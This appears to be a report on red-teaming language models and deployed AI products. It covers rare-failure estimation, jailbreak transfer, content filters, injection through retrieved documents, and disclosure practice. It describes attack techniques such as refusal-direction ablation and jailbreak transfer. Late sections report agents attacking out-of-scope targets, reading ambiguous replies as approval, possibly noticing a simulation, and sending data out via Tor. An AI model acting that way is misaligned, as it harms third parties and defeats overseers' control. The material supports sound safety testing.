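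### Checks against brute-force sampling

For each of the 313 requests, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 steered replies with the rate in 10,000 ordinary replies. The two generally agreed on all five models. With the same number of replies, steered estimates were closer to the 10,000-reply rate than estimates from ordinary sampling were. The researchers conclude that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, and that about 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001.

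They also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on sycophancy and on hallucination (making up facts), with 20 leading but harmless questions for each. For these tests, they added a vector for the trait instead of ablating refusal. Steered sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

Steering reduces the number of samples needed, but it doesn't save computing time. Each steered reply takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary one because it requires probabilities from both the steered and original models, and the trial replies add to the total.

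The brute-force figures are also a weak standard for checking estimates of the rarest outputs. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%, and one harmful reply is compatible with a rate between 0.0003% and 0.06%. The comparison leaves out requests that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 attempts. These make up 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo 3 in the table above, so the comparison provides less evidence about models that rarely produce harmful replies.

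Leaving out requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful reply also distorts the comparison for the rest. If a request's true rate is one in 100,000, it enters the comparison only when a harmful reply happens to turn up, and the brute-force estimate is then at least ten times too high. Both methods also use the same judge, so their agreement is not evidence that the judge is right.

### Failures that the steered model rarely produces

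A larger problem arises when a model can fail in several ways and steering brings out only some of them. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful reply, each with a probability of 0.00005. The steered copy gives the first kind 20% of the time and the second once in 100,000 replies. In 99% of runs with 1,000 replies, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 1%, it appears with a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the underestimate when the second kind is missing, because it is calculated only from the replies that were sampled.

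Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem when they estimated how often fine-tuned models write insecure code. They made failures more common by reversing the effect of the fine-tuning on the token probabilities, rather than by steering. Reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation for one-line answers, which fail in a single way, but its estimates were sometimes far off for longer functions, which fail in several ways. Extrapolation avoided these large errors. It measures the failure rate in a strongly altered model, estimates how fast the rate changes with the strength of the alteration, and extends that trend back to the original model.

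Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also report that extrapolation beats importance sampling, in this case on Qwen 3 4B. But they sampled from a copy of the model with the refusal direction fully removed and didn't use the tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on, so their comparison doesn't settle which method is better.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from running the steered method on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples, averaged over five runs.

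| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 ordinary replies | Harmful share of steered replies | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | 129% |

Steering lowered the share of harmful replies for two of the three types and barely raised it for the other. The effective sample size for illegal goods was 1.0. For disinformation, five ordinary runs of the same size would typically have come within about 10% of the reference, so steering did worse than no steering. These outputs were not very rare, which leaves less to gain from steering, and Liu and colleagues may have tuned their copy of the steered method less well than its inventors did. Liu and colleagues' own method had errors of 14% to 26%. It samples only from the original model, but pauses at intervals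 to continue more of the unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards harm.

Ablating the refusal direction may not be enough to stop some models from refusing. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), ablating one direction suppressed refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. A copy that still refuses produces few harmful replies to reweight. The tuning also requires some harmful replies among the trial samples. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement by training the copy towards the rare event with a separate signal. They tested their method in two small models on events as rare as one in a billion, but these events were easy to verify, such as the appearance of a particular token.

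When a method misses a failure, its estimate of the failure rate is usually too low, sometimes zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, argue that an overestimate causes false alarms and wasted auditing, while an underestimate can hide a real failure. A tester making a safety decision may therefore prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

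### Average-case and worst-case risk

So far, the estimates concern one request at a time. Average-case risk is the chance of harm over all the requests a model receives, weighted by how common each one is. Worst-case risk is the chance for the most dangerous request anyone could send:

$R_{\text{average}} = \sum_c D(c)\,Q(c) \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \max_c Q(c)$

Here $D(c)$ is the share of traffic that consists of request $c$, and $Q(c)$ is the chance of a harmful reply to it. Suppose that, of 1,000 equally common requests, 999 each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply and the last has a 50% chance. The average chance is about 0.05%, but an attacker who finds the last request and sends only that will get a harmful reply about half the time.

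*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare outputs because a change in the inputs can make them much more common. Wu and Hilton estimate how often random inputs lead to a given output when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Angell and colleagues instead keep the input fixed and let the reply vary.

Small changes in wording can shift the risk of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates favours overestimates, so the researchers checked 100 requests with ordinary sampling, drawing 100 replies to each. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to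 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst paraphrases.

They then used the estimates to predict the risk from new requests. If a share $F(\tau)$ of requests has a chance of harm no higher than $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$1 - F(\tau)^n$

For example, if 1% of requests have a chance of harm above 10%, a set of 100 new requests has a 63% probability of including at least one of them. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups. An operator would need a sample of real traffic, and the prediction would become outdated when that traffic changed.

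The formula assumes that new requests come from the same source as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an adaptive attacker who rewords the request after each refusal. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could guide a search for jailbreaks. Using them, an attacker with the model's weights could see that a rewording had raised the chance of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, although the model still refused nearly every time.

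## Testing a deployed product

A model's failure rate, even when measured precisely, can differ widely from that of a product built on it. For example, when a customer writes to an online shop's customer-service assistant, the shop's software checks her account and counts her recent messages, and a filter checks her new message. The software then combines the message with a system prompt about returns and refunds, her order history and a few pages from the help centre. The model may call a tool, such as one that issues refunds, before another filter checks its reply. Later, the shop or the company that hosts the model may review the conversation and close an account that broke the rules.

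Model developers use similar layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse. A product may therefore rely on the same internal signals that researchers study, although its users can't see them.

| Part of the product | Can a text scanner test it? | Can a white-box notebook test it? |
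|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, if it sends messages through the product | Only with the model's weights and the text of the prompt |
| Input and output filters | Yes, but it may not show which filter acted | No, unless the tester has a copy of the filter too |
| Retrieved documents | Only if the tester can plant a test document | Partly: it can show how the model reacts to planted text |
| Tools and permissions | Partly: the tester also needs the tools' logs | No |
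| Rate limits | Yes, as can any script that sends many messages | No |
| Account bans | Rarely, because a ban may come days later | No |
| Silent model updates | Yes, by repeating the same tests | No, because a downloaded copy doesn't change |

Suppose the system prompt tells the model to pass any refund above £50 to a member of staff, and a scanner finds a message that makes the assistant announce a £400 refund. The model may have announced it without calling the refund tool. It could also issue a refund and then deny it, so only the payment records can show what happened. If the refund was real, the best fix is probably to make the tool reject refunds above £50. That limit applies whatever the model writes, and a programmer can check it with an ordinary software test.

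To test attacks through retrieved documents, the tester has to put a harmless instruction where an attacker could put a harmful one, for example in a product review that a shop's assistant summarises. Running the model in a notebook can show whether it follows the instruction, but not whether the shop's software would fetch that review.

Rate limits and bans reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts, 18% in 20, and 5% in five. Closing an account after five suspicious messages would therefore stop most such attackers, unless they can open 20 accounts, which would give them 100 attempts.

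A provider may also update a model without changing the name that the shop's software uses to call it. Repeating the same tests can reveal this, but only with enough attempts. A rise from 5 successes in 100 attempts to 10 in 100 could easily be chance, while a rise from 50 to 100 in 1,000 almost certainly isn't.

### Breaking a product without gradients

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which built PyRIT, has tested more than 100 generative AI products, and in January 2025 it published eight lessons from that work. The team describes an attack by listing the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness and the impact. In the shop, the actor might be a seller who hides an instruction in a product review. The weakness would be a refund tool that acts on the model's requests without checking them, and the impact would be a refund that the shop didn't owe. The actor can also be an ordinary customer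 who causes a failure by accident.

The team advises testers to start by considering what the system can do and where people use it, because the same model could cause different harms in a shop than in a clinic.

Another lesson is that attackers don't need gradients to break an AI system. Most can't access a commercial model's weights, and simple methods such as rewording a request by hand often work. Some flaws are outside the model. The team found that one service that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made video that caused the server to send requests to internal systems. Making the model refuse every harmful request wouldn't have fixed this flaw, and testing with a list of jailbreak prompts or a notebook wouldn't have found it.

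These lessons come from experience. The team didn't run a controlled comparison of white-box and black-box attacks on the 100 products, so nobody knows how many more flaws gradient-based methods would have found.

### Testing the wrong layer

Even a suitable tool can miss its target if its messages aren't in the format the product expects. Walton (2026), in *LLMHaxor Update*, describes this problem from client work at the security company TrustedSec. Connecting a tool such as PyRIT to a client's application used to require custom adapters, but now testers often only have to adjust a JSON message. They still have to stay logged in, obtain access tokens (temporary login credentials) and notice when the tokens expire. Walton warns that testers who get the message format wrong may not be testing the layer they think they are.

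Such errors can make a product look safe. Suppose a scanner sends 840 prompts to the shop's assistant, but its login expires after 200. The other 640 replies are copies of the login page, which contain nothing harmful. If 20 of the 200 real replies were harmful, the true rate is 10%, but the scanner reports 20 out of 840, or 2.4%. One precaution is to insert an ordinary question with a known answer every 20 prompts or so, and to stop the test if the reply doesn't contain that answer.

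Many chat products now stream their replies over WebSockets, which are connections that stay open. Walton's tool uses a part of the web-testing program Burp Suite that didn't support them, so Walton added a converter. The tool also runs without internet access or special permissions, because some clients make testers work on a machine the client supplies. On such a machine, a tester may be unable to install a large toolkit or send replies to an outside model for judging.

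A tool's default settings can also make test results less representative of the deployed product. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) presents a package of 14 open-source testing tools and explains how users can modify them. For example, users can change CyberSecEval to include a security-oriented system prompt. If a tester can't supply the product's own system prompt, her results describe the model under different instructions from those it receives in the product.

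### The same model with and without filters

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured how much filters change the results of jailbreak tests. They ran ten published attacks on seven models, using 417 harmful requests, and checked whether various filters would have flagged the prompts or the replies. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which let the researchers count false alarms too.

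The table shows six of the attacks on Mistral 7B. DrAttack splits the request into parts that look harmless, and CodeChameleon disguises the request as a programming task. The last three columns give the share of attacks that each filter missed in both the prompt and the reply.

| Attack | Success without a filter | Missed by Llama Guard | Missed by OpenAI's moderation filter | Missed by InjecGuard |
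|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 13% | 37% | 57% |
| PAIR | 94% | 9% | 18% | 53% |
| TAP | 98% | 8% | 28% | 55% |
| Adaptive | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 26% | 29% | 38% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 20% | 64% | 0% |

An attack that a filter misses may still fail, because the model may refuse. On Llama 2, for example, Llama Guard missed 35% of AutoDAN's attacks, but only 17% had worked even without a filter. A customer of the product would see a harmful reply only if the attack got past both the filter and the model. If $a$ is the success rate without a filter and $m$ the share that the filter misses, the success rate $s$ of the whole system must satisfy

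$\max(0,\; a + m - 1) \le s \le \min(a, m)$

Adding Llama Guard lowers AutoDAN's success rate on Mistral from 98% to between 11% and 13%. DrAttack's success rate is between 0% and 26%, a range too wide to show how well the two layers work together.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical success of jailbreaks. But a real product runs only some of these filters, and may lack the one that detects a given attack. Running many at once would block more harmless messages. Three filters that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages, independently of one another, would together flag about 14%.

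The study's attacks also targeted models, and an attacker who knows about a filter can adapt to it. In February 2026, the UK's AISI announced an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Safeguards may also react more to the form of a jailbreak than to its content. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. But three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks. Those systems might be robust, or they might have misunderstood the rewritten requests, or they might have refused because they recognised the jailbreak format. A shop's AI assistant that behaves like this could pass a test made up only of jailbreaks and still answer the same harmful requests when they are worded plainly.

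### Results with safeguards switched off

Government testers sometimes remove a model's filters to measure what it can do without them. AISI can have developers' cyber classifiers switched off for this purpose, according to its report on an incident during its own cyber tests. AISI adds that these tests, which also gave the models open internet access, don't reflect how the public gets the models.

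AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with its cyber classifiers off, and published the results in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on simulated targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

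The 29.2% rate was measured in one configuration, and the missing classifiers were only one part of that configuration. The model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The rate could be different in a product where a person answers these questions or where the instructions differ, although the model still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. AISI's main concern is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

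OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this kind of activity, but a test without them can't show how often they succeed. To measure that, AISI would have to run the same tasks with the classifiers on and compare the two rates. The test without safeguards does show what the model might do if they failed, which matters to anyone deciding how much to rely on them.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's December 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, again without safeguards, took control of a simulated company network in every completed run. This was easier than it would be in a real company because nobody was there to respond to the attack, one of Windows' protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI also noted that a larger budget or help from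 a person could have improved the models' results, so the test doesn't give an upper limit on their abilities.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The article also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the task in 5 hours and 18 minutes for $50, while Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The lower figures are probably from one unusually fast run.

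### From open models to closed products

A tester without access to a closed model's weights can look for attacks on an open model first. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attacker who uses the gradients of a stand-in model to find a prompt, then sends that prompt to the real target. Only text can transfer this way, not a steering vector or a free embedding.

Whether the prompt still works depends heavily on the stand-in and the target. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025) developed prompts on two Llama models and tested them on three OpenAI models. The table gives the higher of the two success rates reported for each combination. JUMP++ is the study's own method, which here starts from AutoDAN's templates.

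| Attack | Stand-in | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 1.9% | 86.5% |
| AdvPrompter | Llama 3 8B | 85.6% | 14.4% | 24.0% |
| JUMP++ | Llama 2 7B | 91.3% | 48.1% | 75.0% |
| JUMP++ | Llama 3 8B | 92.3% | 51.9% | 82.7% |

With AdvPrompter, changing the stand-in model from Llama 2 to Llama 3 cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 86.5% to 24.0% but more than doubled it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A tester who tried only one stand-in could easily have misjudged either product.

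*TAO-Attack* (2026) also found uneven transfer. A suffix optimised on Vicuna 7B worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) offers an explanation. Attacks such as GCG work partly by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful words in a request. When the researchers moved GCG suffixes to another model, the measured importance of the suffix fell from 63% to 35%, leaving the model better able to detect the harmful words.

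An attacker can make a jailbreak more likely to transfer by making the stand-in model more like the target. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that jailbreaks transferred better after distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports strong transfer to closed models. Its attack also transferred easily between open models, which the paper attributes to shared fine-tuning data and safety training.

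A jailbreak found on an open model is worth trying on the product, but its success rate on the open model is a poor estimate of its success rate on the product. If it fails on the product, the tester has learned little, because a prompt developed on a different open model might work. Internal attacks and prompt attacks are correlated on small open models, but an outside tester can't use those correlations to assess a closed model because they can't run the internal attack on it.

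### When the product runs on open weights

If the shop builds its assistant on an open-weight model, its staff can run both red-teaming scans and tests inside the model on the exact weights its customers use. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) uses garak to scan a similar assistant, an internal company chatbot built on an open-weight model. The shop's staff could also load their model in a notebook and check whether its refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, or whether fine-tuning on customer conversations has weakened those refusals.

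Angell and colleagues use steered models to estimate how often the unaltered model gives a rare harmful reply. Their method would be especially useful to a product's operator, which has the system prompt, the sampling settings and a record of real requests, and so could make the estimate for the conditions in which customers use the product. The operator would then have to run the harmful replies through its output filter to estimate how many would reach a customer.

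White-box access also allows defences that a customer of a closed API couldn't build. GradSafe, one of the filters Xin and colleagues tested, checks a model's gradients for patterns typical of jailbreaks. On Mistral 7B, it caught 91% of PAIR's attacks but only 9% of DrAttack's and none of CodeChameleon's, so an operator would still need other filters.

These test results apply to the product only if the notebook runs the same model with the same setup as the shop. The shop may serve a quantized copy or use a different chat template. Staff can compare checksums of the weight files, then check whether both versions give the same replies to a few fixed prompts with random sampling off. Even then, batching and hardware may cause small differences.

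Attackers benefit from open weights too. Someone who knows which model the shop uses can download it and search for jailbreaks at home, without rate limits or bans, and send only the best prompt to the shop. The earlier calculation about five attempts per account no longer applies, because the attacker has already made thousands of attempts on their own copy.

Fine-tuning the model offers some protection, since the attacker has only the original. But *One Leak Away* (2025) treats knowing the original as a realistic advantage for an attacker, and notes that companies such as Replit and Phind have said publicly which open models they fine-tuned. A cautious operator would therefore search for jailbreaks on the public model and try them on its fine-tuned model, as an attacker would.

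### Permission and disclosure

Testing the shop's assistant can involve several companies. The shop can permit attacks on its own software, but the model's provider may have separate rules about jailbreak attempts and could ban the shop's account. The test can also leak personal data, for example if PyRIT sends a reply containing a customer's address to a judge model at another company.

Permission to attack one system doesn't cover other systems that an agent reaches from it. In July 2026, during what AISI calls a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Sensible precautions for the shop would be invented customers, a refund tool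 connected to a dummy payment system, blocked internet access and a person who can stop the test.

Testers should report a flaw to whoever can fix it. The shop is responsible for the refund limit, while a jailbreak that works on the bare model is a matter for the model's developer and may affect every other product built on that model. Testers do not yet routinely notify developers before publishing. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing Dreadnode's results, which quoted harmful outputs word for word.

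Computer security has long-standing procedures for reporting flaws privately, and in September 2025 AISI published work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting them to AI safeguards. These procedures don't fit jailbreaks well, because a programmer can often correct a software bug in one place, while a model trained to refuse the reported prompt may still comply with rewordings of it. The tester should therefore report the kind of attack along with the example, and try new variants after the fix.

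### What a repeatable test needs on record

To repeat a test or check whether a fix worked, people need to know exactly what the tester did. The record for the shop's assistant might look like this.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The chat window on the live website, reached through a test account |
| Version and date | Model name and snapshot, version 14 of the system prompt, 3 November 2026 |
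| Safeguards | Both filters on, refund tool connected to dummy payments |
| Settings | The product's own temperature, a new conversation for each attempt |
| Attempts | 84 prompts with ten attempts each |
| Judge | Model, version and instructions, with error rates on 200 replies labelled by hand |
| Results | Successes per reply and per prompt, full transcripts, tool logs |
| Lost data | 12 attempts excluded because the login had expired |

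The package from Kaplan and colleagues pins the version of every tool it contains, so two teams can run the same software. It can't prevent a model on someone else's servers from changing, so the date of the test matters.

A test report should describe the judge in full because the choice of judge can change the result substantially. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that widely used judging methods based on GPT-4 overestimate attack success by 27% on average. One reason is that they count any harmful text as a success, even if it doesn't answer the attacker's request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers define success explicitly, validate the judge, give competing attacks the same number of replies, and report how failures add up over repeated attempts.

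The record should also include the rule for ending the test. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops once they are precise enough. This saves computing time, but the number of attempts varies with the results. A tester who stops at the first success will usually overestimate the success rate, since a success on the third attempt would count as one in three.

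Published safety documents also need a date. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. Among other changes, the revision expands on the limits of the alignment tests and explains that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anyone who cites the card as evidence about a product should state which version they used.
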